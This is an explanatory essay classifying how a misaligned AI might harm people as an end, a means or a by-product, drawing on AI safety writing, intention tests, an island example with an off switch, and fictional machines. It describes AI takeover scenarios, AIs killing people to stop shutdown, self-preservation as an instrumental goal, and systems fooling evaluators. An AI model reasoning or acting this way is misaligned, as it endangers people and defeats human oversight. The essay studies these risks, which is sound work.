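# Harm as an end, a means or a by-product in misaligned AI catastrophes

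## What does it mean for an AI to harm people as an end, a means or a by-product?

A misaligned AI is an artificial intelligence system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. AI risk researchers worry that such a system, once capable enough, could kill or injure people on a very large scale, perhaps after taking control of most human affairs. They disagree about how likely this is, partly because they disagree about why the system would do it. Its goal might be to make people suffer or die, which is called terminal harm (harm as an end). It might instead harm people because doing so helps it achieve a different goal, which is called instrumental harm (harm as a means). Or people might die as a side effect of what it does for other reasons, as fish die downstream of a factory, which is called incidental harm (harm as a by-product).

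### Misaligned systems and their goals

Some definitions of misalignment are broader than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a broad one, in which a misaligned system has a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. This includes an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, threaten and expose them, which nobody had intended. It also includes harmless cases. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The agent had learned a goal that fitted its training but was not the one its designers intended, an error called goal misgeneralisation. Sometimes the fault lies in the goal that people give the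 system. In another experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without improving the answers.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind define misalignment more narrowly, as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. They call the harm misuse if a user orders it, and a mistake if the AI does not realise what its actions will lead to, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. Their "knowingly" also covers harm that comes from a learned bias, or from a sincere but wrong belief that the harmful act is good. Whether the AI knows matters most when the harm is a by-product. An AI that poisons a river while making something else is misaligned in this sense if it knows that people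 drink the water, and has made a mistake if it does not. Discussions of catastrophe mostly concern harm that the AI knows it is causing, since a very capable system would have a fair idea of what its actions do.

Here, attributing a goal to a system is a way of predicting its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the name "intentional stance" to treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires in order to predict and explain what it does. He applied it to people, animals and machines, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. If we say that a chess program wants to checkmate its opponent, we are predicting that it will steer towards checkmate whatever the opponent plays. Saying that the coin agent's goal was a place rather than the coin amounts to predicting that it will run past a coin lying elsewhere, which it did.

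Such predictions are less reliable for language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts them with animals, whose drives (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating) an observer can usually guess. The observer can then use those drives and the animal's actions to infer what it believes. With a language model, the observer is often unsure of both the drives and the beliefs. The definitions that follow do not depend on whether a machine can have intentions in the sense that a criminal court would require.

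A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps with another goal. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page in the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of people manufacturing plastic because it is useful. The page compares some deliberately unrealistic terminal goals for a powerful AI: calculating digits of pi, filling the universe with diamond, and keeping its own reward button pressed. These goals have almost nothing in common, but factories would help with all of them, and so would staying switched on. Similarly, a robot fetching coffee has a reason to avoid trucks even if it has no fear of death, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is destroyed. An agent that reasons well keeps an instrumental goal only as long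 as it is useful, so such a robot would wreck itself if that were somehow the best way to deliver the coffee.

A goal can therefore be dangerous without being harmful in itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that almost any goal could cause a catastrophe through the instrumental goals it gives rise to. Developers can also confuse means with ends when they specify what a system should pursue. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe that reward functions (the scores that training pushes a system to raise) often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means. They construct a simple example in which even a slight mixture produces severe misalignment.

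### The three kinds of harm

The same distinction applies to harm. Terminal harm is harm to people that the AI wants for its own sake. Instrumental harm is harm that the AI causes because either the harm itself or the use of the people harmed advances another goal. Forced labour is instrumental in this sense because the AI gains from the work, even though the workers' exhaustion doesn't help it. Incidental harm results from the AI's actions but contributes nothing to its goals.

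*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives three main reasons why people might die if misaligned AIs seized power, and these match the three kinds of harm fairly well. Killing people might make the takeover more likely to succeed, or help the AIs keep power afterwards. The AIs' industrial expansion might kill people, for instance by boiling the oceans. Or the AIs might actively want to kill people.

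The categories in these notes do not match the three kinds of harm exactly. Industrial expansion includes taking the biosphere apart for energy and material, and if that material includes human bodies, the AI is using people and the harm is a means to its goal. Active wishes include altering people without their consent until they are effectively someone else. An AI could want that without aiming to harm anyone, and such goals fit none of the three kinds.

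### Two tests

Two questions are enough to sort most cases.

1. Suppose the people somehow came through unharmed and all else stayed equal. Would the AI's goals fare worse, or equally well? If worse, the harm was an end or a means. If equally well, it was a by-product.
2. Would the AI still want the harm if the harm brought nothing else? If so, it was an end.

The first of these closely resembles the "test of failure" from the philosophy of law, which Duff proposes in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*. The test is whether the action would have failed if an effect that the agent expected had not occurred. In one of Duff's cases, a Mr Barrett exploded a bomb against a prison wall to free his Fenian friends, killed twelve people living nearby and was convicted of murder. But he was trying to make a hole in the wall, and his plan would have gone no worse if everyone had survived. Duff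 therefore counts the deaths as a side effect, and would do so even if Barrett had been certain they would happen.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns a similar idea into a formal definition of intention for AI systems. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were guaranteed the money without the fire, he would no longer want to light it, so he intends to get the money. He would still want to light it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

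The first test gives consistent answers only once two points of interpretation are settled. One is whether the actual facts or the agent's beliefs count. Duff imagines a man who writes to Pat posing as a poor widow. Pat sees through the letter but sends money anyway. The man didn't need to deceive Pat, but he believed he did when he wrote, and for Duff that is enough to make the deception his intended means. By the same reasoning, an AI that kills people to stop them interfering has harmed them as a means, even if they would never have interfered.

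We also need to decide what "all else" includes. Strictly speaking, an AI that kills people to keep them from a switch only needs the switch left alone. If we imagine the people alive but the switch still untouched, the AI is no worse off, and the deaths would count as a by-product, which is absurd. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, no clear resolution of it has emerged. For sorting AI catastrophes, a workable reading is to remove the harm, whatever the harm would have brought about, and any use the AI was making of the people, and to keep everything else the same.

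### An island with a computing plant

Suppose an AI runs a computing plant on an inhabited island and values only the plant's output, which is 1,000 units if nothing interferes, and that killing the residents would not reduce that output. The cost of sparing is what the AI gives up, measured by its own goals, if it leaves the residents unharmed. Three versions of the story follow.

(a) The plant's waste heat kills the residents. Shielding them would use up 2 units.

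(b) The heat is harmless, but the residents hold an off switch and will use it with 10% probability before the plant has produced anything. Leaving them alone therefore reduces expected output by 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 units.

(c) There is no heat problem and no switch. The AI values output as before, and it also values the harm itself, at 300 units.

| Case | Value to the AI if the residents die | Value if it spares them | Cost of sparing | Cost of sparing with no switch on the island |
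|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Waste heat | 1,000 | 998 | 2 | 2 |
| (b) Off switch | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| (c) Wish to harm | 1,300 | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |

Under the first test, the deaths in (a) are a by-product, because the plant would still produce 1,000 units if the residents were immune to heat. Sparing them could still take resources, since the test assumes they survive without any help, whereas in practice someone has to provide the shielding. In (b), residents who survive still hold their switch, so the AI can expect 900 units instead of 1,000. In (c), it gets 1,000 units instead of 1,300 if the residents survive. The harm in both cases is therefore an end or a means, and the second test shows which. Without any further benefit, the harm would be worth nothing to the AI in (b), so it is a means there, but it would still be worth 300 units in (c), so there it is an end.

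Removing the switch shows the practical difference. In (b), the AI then loses nothing by sparing the residents, so it no longer has a motive to harm them, as one would expect of an instrumental goal. This holds only if the AI believes the switch is gone for good and doesn't expect the residents to build another. In (c), removing a switch doesn't remove the motive. Even if the residents did hold one, raising the AI's loss from sparing them to 400, removing it would still leave a loss of 300.

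Rewarding the AI for leaving the residents alone gives a different pattern. It accepts an offer of 5 units in (a), because 998 + 5 is more than 1,000, but the offer is far too small in (b) and (c). Redwood Research similarly argues that in real catastrophes, a very slight motivation to keep people alive could be enough to prevent deaths from industrial expansion, but would be unlikely to do much to stop an AI from killing people to take over or because it actively wants to kill them.

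The ranking of 2, 100 and 300 comes from the numbers chosen, not from the kinds of harm. If the AI lost 500 units by shielding the residents, it would have to give up more to prevent the by-product than to prevent either of the other harms. If the probability that the residents would use their switch were one in a thousand, the AI would give up only 1 unit by sparing them in (b). In (c), its wish to harm them could be weak. The AI's choices also depend on the assumption that it loses nothing by killing. If the residents could put up a fight that lost the AI 150 units, it would leave them alone in (b) but still attack them in (c). In (a) it does not have to attack anyone, because the residents die unless it protects them.

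### Same deaths, different reasons

Everyone on the island dies in all three versions, so the number of deaths can't show whether the AI harms people as an end, a means or a by-product. That depends on the AI's reasons. Philosophers make the same point with an example of two bomber pilots. One aims at civilians to break the enemy's will, while the other aims at a military target and knows that civilians nearby will die. Both may be equally certain to kill the same number of people.

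To find out the reason, an outsider has to look at what the AI would do if circumstances changed. Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of their definition for this purpose. If a system would act differently were an outcome guaranteed in advance, it is acting to bring that outcome about. The AI on the island was killing the residents as a means if it loses interest in them once the switch is gone. If it turns down free shielding, it wants something from their deaths.

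The method gives sensible answers in simple cases. When the coin is placed directly in front of the video game agent, the agent carries on to the end of the level, so it was never after the coin. When a user asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, about chewing aspirin for a suspected heart attack, it told the user to get emergency help. When told that an ambulance was already coming, it answered the question. But the method can also give wrong answers. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had meant to teach the user how to make the explosive. A more plausible reading is that the added sentence alerted the model to what it was translating. Another worry is that a system with misaligned goals may look helpful because being helpful serves those goals,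 as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out.

One event can also have several reasons. Ward and colleagues give the example of Alice, who donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, but who would keep her money if she stood to gain only one of these. Likewise, an AI might have two reasons to kill people that justify the trouble only when combined. Or each reason might be enough without the others. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a superintelligent AI with no concern for people would destroy them for the energy it could extract from the biosphere and the sun, and would also have reason to destroy them because they might build a rival superintelligence. He calls the outcome overdetermined. If the heat, the switch and the wish to harm are all present on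 one island, with the shielding supplied at the outset, the AI loses 402 units by sparing the residents. Removing the switch reduces the loss to 302 units, and the residents still die.

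## Why did researchers turn from hostile machines to indifferent ones?

People who explain AI risk to the public often begin by asking their audience to forget the films. The journalist Kelsey Piper did this on a podcast in March 2021, calling it ridiculous to imagine robots that come to deeply loathe humanity and then come with guns. skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes her remark as typical but thinks it misdescribes the films. The two tests support this view, since most famous fictional machines harm people as a means.

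### Four fictional machines

The clearest exception is AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967). AM began as a military system, killed nearly everyone in a nuclear war, and has kept the last five people alive for over a century to torture them. If it only wanted people out of the way, it would have killed these five as well. The torture brings it no labour, information or safety, but AM wants it anyway, so the harm is an end.

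By contrast, Skynet, the defence network in *The Terminator* (1984), decides to exterminate people because it sees them all as a threat, "not just the ones on the other side", as a soldier from the future explains. In the sequel, Skynet's operators panic when it becomes self-aware and try to shut it down. It fires its missiles at Russia because it knows that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home. Skynet kills both groups as a means to an end. It kills the Americans because they might switch it off, and the Russians because attacking them will provoke the counterattack. People may never have been a real threat in the first film, but the classification depends on what Skynet believed.

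HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills most of its crew after two astronauts discuss disconnecting it. It tells the survivor that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. Arthur C. Clarke's novel adds a second reason. HAL has orders to report information accurately but also to hide the true purpose of the voyage from the two men, and it will not have to lie to them if they are dead. In both explanations, HAL kills as a means to another goal. Mission Control could have removed the second motive in the novel by lifting the secrecy.

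The robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot" to English, are harder to classify. They are artificial workers who rebel and exterminate humanity. One of them, Radius, says he wants no master and wants to rule over others, which makes the killing a means to power. He also despises people for giving orders while robots do the work. Yet the robots spare one man because he works with his hands, as they do, so they don't seem to want to kill people for its own sake.

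skluug suspects that critics of *The Terminator* are really remembering *The Matrix*, in which a program called Agent Smith makes a speech comparing humanity to a plague. Whatever the cause of the confusion, fiction had plenty of machines that kill for instrumental reasons long before AI researchers wrote about them. What the researchers dropped was the assumption that a dangerous machine would have something like human emotions. They also dropped the assumption that it would need a quarrel with people. HAL and Skynet attack when they think someone is a threat to them or their mission, whereas the machine in the newer picture could kill people who had never threatened it.

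### The argument against anthropomorphism

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an influential early account of that picture in "Artificial Intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He spends much of the chapter arguing against anthropomorphism, the habit of expecting human traits in things that are not human.

Yudkowsky starts with genetics. If a complex adaptation needed ten genes, and each gene were independently present in half the population, only one individual in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 would have the complete adaptation. A gene that works only in combination with others gives no reliable advantage until those others are common, so complex adaptations have to become nearly universal in a sexually reproducing species. He thinks this explains why people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and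 surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions.

People share the same mental machinery, so they can predict one another fairly well by imagining themselves in the other person's place. This method has no such basis when the other mind is an AI. Yudkowsky suggests that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. He compares the mistake of judging an AI by human reactions to old magazine covers on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and never asked whether an insect would. Another of his examples is Agent Smith, a program in *The Matrix* whose face shows ordinary human disgust.

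People can anthropomorphise a mind even when they know it is not human. Yudkowsky cites a 1996 experiment in which Barrett and Keil told stories about God to people who firmly believed that God could be in several places at once. When these people retold the stories or answered questions about them, they described a God who was in one place and did one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories about a superintelligent computer named Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. They also anthropomorphised the computer strongly, though less than the first group anthropomorphised God.

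The argument is no more reason to expect a kind machine than a cruel one. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) complains about storytellers who announce that AIs will attack with robot armies or cure cancer, without explaining what would lead a particular AI to do either. He calls this error the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. A superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities, but that doesn't mean the future will be full of them, because the superintelligence would also need a motive to make them.

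These arguments support a weaker conclusion than people sometimes draw from them. If a machine's intelligence tells us little about its goals, we can't infer from it that the machine will hate us or that such hatred would be rare. Showing that hatred is rare would take a separate argument about where goals come from. Yudkowsky was also writing about the whole range of possible minds, whereas companies now train language models on human writing, including stories about murderous computers. Some resemblance to human motives is therefore more plausible in these models than in an arbitrary design.

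### The sentence about atoms

Yudkowsky imagines an AI that works out how to design proteins and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order. It then pays, blackmails or fools someone into mixing the vials that arrive. The mixture forms a primitive molecular machine, which builds better ones until the AI can rearrange all the matter in the solar system and has no need of robot armies. In the chapter's best-known sentence, which ends the scenario, Yudkowsky writes that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms that it can use ...".

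The harm in this sentence is a means, because an AI that takes people apart for their atoms is using them. Writers often quote it as an example of harm as a by-product. The confusion is understandable, because the previous sentence in the chapter makes the broader point that the rearrangement will be fatal unless the AI chooses it with the effect on people in mind. That point also covers by-products, such as deaths from the heat that the AI's machinery gives off.

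Yudkowsky himself has treated the use of people's atoms as a means. In a challenge that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes and answers in Caplan (2016), Yudkowsky listed it under "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals call for many of the same means. He wrote that an AI that wants only paperclips doesn't hate you, but it could make paperclips from your atoms, so leaving you alive has an opportunity cost. This opportunity cost is the same thing as the cost of sparing.

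For the atoms alone, that cost would be tiny. All living people together weigh very roughly 400 million tonnes, which is less than a ten-trillionth of the mass of the Earth. An AI with the whole planet at its disposal would lose almost nothing by leaving their bodies out. Killing people for their atoms is a means, like killing the islanders over their off switch, but sparing them would cost the AI little, as with the waste heat. (Keeping people alive would take more than leaving their bodies alone, since they also need air, food and a bearable temperature.)

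The idea of the indifferent machine reached a much wider public after 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* lists Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates among those who had voiced concern by 2015. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, explained the idea in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). He wrote that extinction would be a "side effect" of AI using all available resources for its goals, not the result of AI "waking up" and wanting to wipe us out. He then quoted the sentence about atoms.

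Muehlhauser's term "side effect" fits people who starve because the AI has covered the farmland with solar panels, but not people whom the AI uses as resources. The difference hardly mattered for his purpose, since he was writing for readers who expected malice and neither kind of death involves any. But his wording may leave readers thinking that an AI without malice could harm people only by accident or neglect, when it might have a use for them or a reason to get rid of them.

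### The charge of projection

Some critics accused the worried researchers of anthropomorphism too. The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that they assume superintelligent robots would want to depose their masters or take over the world. *Existential risk from AI* quotes his suggestion that AI might instead "naturally develop along female lines" and solve problems without any desire to dominate. Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, argued that evolution gave people drives such as self-preservation, and that engineers have no reason to build them into machines.

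Two other critics thought a machine would need real malice to be dangerous. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expected AI to remain a tool for centuries because nobody would be able to make it human-like enough to be malevolent. The philosopher John Searle argued in a review of Bostrom's book that malice requires consciousness and that computers have none. He accepted that a conscious person could program robots to kill every human in sight, but he ruled out machines that set out to destroy us because they wanted to.

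MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* answers Brooks and Searle partly with an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell is concerned about a machine that is very good at choosing actions by their expected results, but whose designers may have specified its objective badly. A sufficiently capable system will have instrumental reasons to keep existing and to acquire resources, whatever its objective. For example, a robot sent to fetch coffee would avoid trucks without fearing death. MIRI concludes that such a system could come to treat people as "resources or competition". In either case, harming them would be a means to its objective.

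This is a good answer to the charge of projection, and Pinker's alternative is open to the same charge because it replaces one human psychology with another. Even if Searle is right that computers lack consciousness, an unconscious planner could still act to prevent people from stopping it, just as a chess program can win games without being conscious. It is harder to say whether future systems will pursue objectives as persistently as Russell assumes. Someone who expects AI systems to do one limited task at a time, without planning beyond it, can accept his reasoning about persistent planners and still not be worried. LeCun could also reply that engineers can choose objectives and limits that give a machine little reason to protect itself. Accusing either side of anthropomorphism doesn't settle this dispute about engineering.

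### For and against the Terminator comparison

In a 2018 conversation with the writer Sam Harris, Yudkowsky said that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who illustrate every article on the subject with a picture of the Terminator. He said that nobody serious thinks computer chips will spontaneously acquire a terminal desire to hurt people. Other complaints are that the films are mostly about a time-travelling android, and that they show a roughly fair fight in which the machines never do anything especially clever. Yudkowsky's chapter explains the fair fight as a requirement of storytelling, since Goliath fighting a fruit fly would not make a good story the way Goliath fighting David does.

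skluug's defence of the comparison is that it gets the main points right. We may build AI more powerful than we are, and it may not share our goals. Most people already know a story in which this happens, so telling them that the real concern is nothing like it makes them feel stupid and then confuses them, because the explanation that follows sounds a lot like the film. skluug also thinks that many experts reject the comparison because they're afraid of sounding silly, and calls this dishonest.

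The journalist Matthew Yglesias agrees in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* (2022), provided people understand that the relevant part is what Skynet does offscreen. He also finds the films politically realistic. The heroine tries to prevent Skynet by destroying the research behind it, but the third film reveals that she only delayed it. Yglesias finds this plausible because competing armed forces would not give up the technology.

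skluug and Yglesias are right about motive, and the experts' complaint about robots full of hatred doesn't fit the Terminator films. But the comparison is misleading about why a machine might attack. An AI could kill people for their atoms, or with its waste heat, even if nobody had threatened it. In Terminator 2, Skynet attacks because its operators tried to shut it down, so a viewer might conclude that a machine nobody threatens is safe.

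Both sides also assume that films affect public opinion, but the evidence for this is limited. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom skluug quotes, believes that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* helped win political support for asteroid defence. But the films came out a few years after astronomers watched a comet hit Jupiter, so it is hard to tell how much they contributed.

The best-known research on stories about AI is by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal at the University of Cambridge. *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019) sorts these stories into four hopes, each with a matching fear. One hope is that AI will give us dominance over others, and the matching fear is an uprising in which AI turns that power against us. AM, which acts from hatred, and Skynet, which acts in self-defence, both belong under uprising, so the scheme does not separate the two motives.

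They and Kate Coughlan then surveyed a representative sample of people in the United Kingdom about these eight narratives for *"Scary Robots"* (2019). A quarter of the respondents thought AI meant robots. Only two of the narratives, AI making life easier and AI extending life, produced more excitement than concern. A survey like this can show that people find the idea of an uprising worrying, but not whether they got the worry from films, or whether they imagine a machine that hates them or one that wants to stay switched on.

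## Why might an AI that is indifferent to people kill them?

In the island example, the plant's waste heat kills residents even though the AI is not hostile to them. A misaligned AI that controlled the whole planet could kill people this way on a larger scale, as long as its goals gave it a use for more and more industry.

### How growth could make the planet unlivable

Economies grow slowly partly because they need workers, who take about twenty years to raise and train. Factories staffed by robots could build more robots and more factories, so their output could double as fast as they could copy themselves, though nobody knows how fast that would be.

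People could start dying long before industry reached any physical limit. Eight billion people depend on fertiliser, electricity and freight, and an indifferent AI would divert these to its own construction sites if that sped up the work. It would also have no reason to limit pollution, because machines don't need clean water or breathable air. Governments limit pollution now because the people it harms can vote, sue or complain, but none of that would work after a takeover.

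Later, the size of the Earth becomes the problem if power use keeps doubling. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts (trillion watts) of power, and the most recent doubling took about four decades.

| Doublings from today | Power use in terawatts | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 640 | Solar panels supplying this power would cover an area as large as all the world's cropland |
| 8 | about 5,000 | The panels would cover most of the world's land |
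| 9 | about 10,000 | Waste heat would warm the Earth's surface by about 6 °C |
| 13 | about 160,000 | Waste heat would exceed the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, and the average surface temperature would pass 80 °C |

The figures for panels assume an average yield of 40 watts per square metre. The figures for heat assume a source such as nuclear fusion, because panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the planet anyway. The heat figures also leave out feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which would make the planet even hotter. The thirteen doublings would take thirteen years if industry doubled every year, or a little over one year if it doubled every month.

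The AI's source of energy would affect how people die. If the AI relied on solar panels, people might lose their farmland while the climate was still bearable. If it used fusion, people could keep their farmland for longer, but the heat would eventually kill the crops and then the farmers. Even a healthy person dies within hours in fully humid air at 35 °C, because sweating no longer cools the body.

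In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares imagines an AI that needs still more energy building a Dyson sphere, a structure around the sun that catches most of its light. The Earth would then freeze. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied under the essay that climate damage from rapid industrialisation is more important and easier to believe.

In all these cases the deaths are a by-product, because the AI's factories would run just as well if people survived the heat, hunger or cold.

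### Why complete indifference is enough

Soares argues that an indifferent AI would have to go out of its way to keep us alive. He wrote his essay for people who expect such an AI to leave us alone, since killing us would take effort and serve no purpose. On the island, shielding the residents takes 2 units of output, and an AI that gives their lives no weight has no reason to use even that much output on them.

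In a simple model, an AI spares people if their survival is worth more to it, including any reward that others offer for it, than what it gives up by sparing them. If the AI is completely indifferent to people and nobody offers a reward, they die whenever sparing them would require it to give up anything, however small.

Soares argues that an indifferent AI would extract energy from the biosphere even though the rest of the solar system holds far more. It could mine asteroids as well, so even a small gain from the biosphere would be reason enough, provided the AI got more energy out than it spent on extraction. He recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about as much energy as collecting ten days' sunlight on the same area, though he says he hasn't checked the figure for years.

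Soares compares people to horses. The number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and he thinks those without an economic use are still here because some people like having them around. Similarly, once an AI could build something more useful to it than a person, people would survive only if it cared about them.

His conclusion follows from strong assumptions. The AI must give people no weight at all, and more resources must always help it achieve its goal. An AI that wanted to finish one modest task and then stop would have no reason to cover the planet with factories. In Redwood Research's notes on deaths from AI takeover, Ryan Greenblatt points out that modest goals in some AIs may not save anyone if several AIs share power. A single AI that wants rapid expansion is enough to cause it, unless the others prevent it or they all agree on limits.

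### What it would cost to spare people

Greenblatt agrees that an AI with no motive to keep people alive would probably kill them through industrial expansion. He thinks a very slight motive could be enough for the AI to spare them, because doing so would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

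A month's delay would lose the AI very little because it could go on expanding into space for billions of years. The expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so an AI that starts later can reach fewer of them. If we assume for simplicity that everything within reach dwindles evenly to nothing over ten billion years, a month's delay would lose the AI about one part in 120 billion. Leaving the Earth its sunlight would also take little from the AI, since the planet intercepts only about one part in two billion of the sun's light.

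The share of its resources that an AI would need to keep people alive also depends on how much else it preserves. Greenblatt thinks protecting the whole planet would take the most, though probably still less than a billionth. Letting the oceans boil and keeping people in shelters would take less. Scanning people's brains and running them as software would take the least, perhaps a trillionth, but he counts this as death for anyone who wouldn't accept it on reflection. An AI with very slight concern for people might therefore save their lives and still destroy everything around them.

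In his reply to Soares, Christiano similarly guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. He argues that with so little to gain, even a tiny preference for people to be alive or dead would decide the outcome, so he thinks Soares should have discussed whether an AI would have such a preference. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on goals most of them barely care about, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they don't believe in.

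In terms of the rule, Soares shows what happens if *w* is zero, while Christiano and Greenblatt show that *c* is probably tiny. Both can be right, as Soares said in the discussion. He insisted that his essay was only about an AI that doesn't care at all, and that whether a real one would care is a separate question.

### How likely is slight concern?

Christiano expects an AI's preferences to form messily, and he sees many ways it could come to care a little about the civilisation that built it. He knows of no convincing account of AI psychology that would make complete indifference nearly certain. Greenblatt adds that aliens the AI met later might reward it for having kept people alive.

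Soares replies that getting an AI to care about people even slightly is almost as hard as solving alignment as a whole, because the difficulty is in what the AI cares about. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expects it to satisfy that preference by building an improved copy. He compares this with people who set out to preserve nature and end up redesigning it so that wild animals no longer suffer. An AI's concern for people helps them only if it is directed at the people who already exist and stays that way as the AI becomes more capable.

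A reader of Greenblatt's notes gives an example of concern that would be enough for an AI to keep people alive. Suppose the AI loses 1 point for each person it kills, gains 10 points for each star it gives to people, and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses itself. If it killed all 8 billion people, it would lose 8 billion points, as many as it would gain from using 8 million stars. It would therefore delay its expansion to keep people alive, but it would never give them a star that it could use itself.

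The same reader thinks training has only about a 1% chance of producing preferences like these in an AI that takes over. The reader argues that if developers could make an AI care about actual people, they would have solved enough of the alignment problem to prevent the takeover. The reader puts the overall chance of slight concern at 10 to 15%, mostly because aliens might offer the AI something in exchange for human survival. Greenblatt puts it at about 85%.

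The reader's argument overlooks the possibility that developers could partly succeed. An AI might care a little about people but much more about something else, and take over for the sake of that other thing. Similarly, governments have cleared forests for farming and kept some of the land as nature reserves. But this only shows that partial success is possible. Nobody has measured how often training would produce it in a system capable of taking over, so the gap between 15% and 85% mostly reflects different intuitions.

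### Byrnes's case for a callous superintelligence

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, gives a more detailed reason to expect indifference in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). He expects artificial superintelligence (ASI) to be a "ruthless sociopath" unless researchers invent new techniques to prevent it. He uses the term for a system that lies, cheats and steals whenever this benefits it, and does not care whether anyone lives or dies.

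Byrnes first asks how an AI could do something very difficult, such as running an innovative company for years. Almost any random series of actions would fail, so something must explain how the AI finds the rare ones that succeed. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. One is imitation, in which the AI learns to predict what a skilled person would do and then does it. The other is consequentialism, by which he means the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them.

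According to Byrnes, today's language models get nearly all their abilities from imitating human writing, and they aren't ruthless by default because most of the people they imitate aren't. Systems trained with consequentialist methods, such as reinforcement learning, instead learn to do whatever works. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to raise a score. If the objective is to make a person happy, forcibly drugging them may be the most reliable way to achieve it. Similarly, a system given a rule against lying learns to avoid getting caught.

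Byrnes argues that imitation alone can't produce a superintelligence, because nobody has done most of what it would need to do. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To develop new sciences and technologies, as humanity did over a similar period, they would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks this choice would have to depend on results, and that over the centuries this selection would outweigh whatever the models had learned from people. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI, but he would be just as worried if it came from language models, because they would have to become consequentialist first.

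People complicate this argument because they also plan for results, yet most of them care about others. Byrnes attributes this concern to social instincts that evolution built into the brain, and says that nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent into an AI. A commenter on his essay suggests that language models might already have acquired one by imitating people. Developers now train these models with more and more reinforcement learning, which could produce a planner that starts out with fairly human goals. Such a planner would also have a reason to resist changes to those goals, which could help its concern for people survive the long process that Byrnes describes.

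His argument also does not rule out an AI that cares slightly about people. Ruthlessness describes how a system pursues its goals, and a ruthless planner whose goals included keeping people alive would pursue that goal ruthlessly too. In his own example, the person the AI drugs is still alive. The argument therefore supports Soares's worry that an AI's concern for people would take the wrong form more than the claim that it would have none.

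### When slight concern is not enough

Even the right kind of concern might fail to save people. Greenblatt describes three conditions under which this could happen.

The AI might be impatient. Greenblatt's estimate of what the AI would lose assumes that it values resources in the distant future about as much as resources now. If it discounts the future by 5% a year, a month's delay reduces the value of everything it hopes to get by about 0.4%, which is about four million times as much as a billionth. But he notes that an impatient AI would also gain less from a slow takeover, and would be more willing to make a deal with people instead.

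Competition between AIs could make an AI lose even more by protecting people. Imagine two AIs whose industries are the same size and double every month. If one pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up with a third of all industry instead of half. Together the AIs lose almost nothing in the long run, but the one that paused loses a third of its share. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. He thinks deaths from pure indifference are possible but less likely. If people die because neither AI paused to protect them, their deaths are still a by-product, but if an AI kills people to seize what they own, it harms them as a means.

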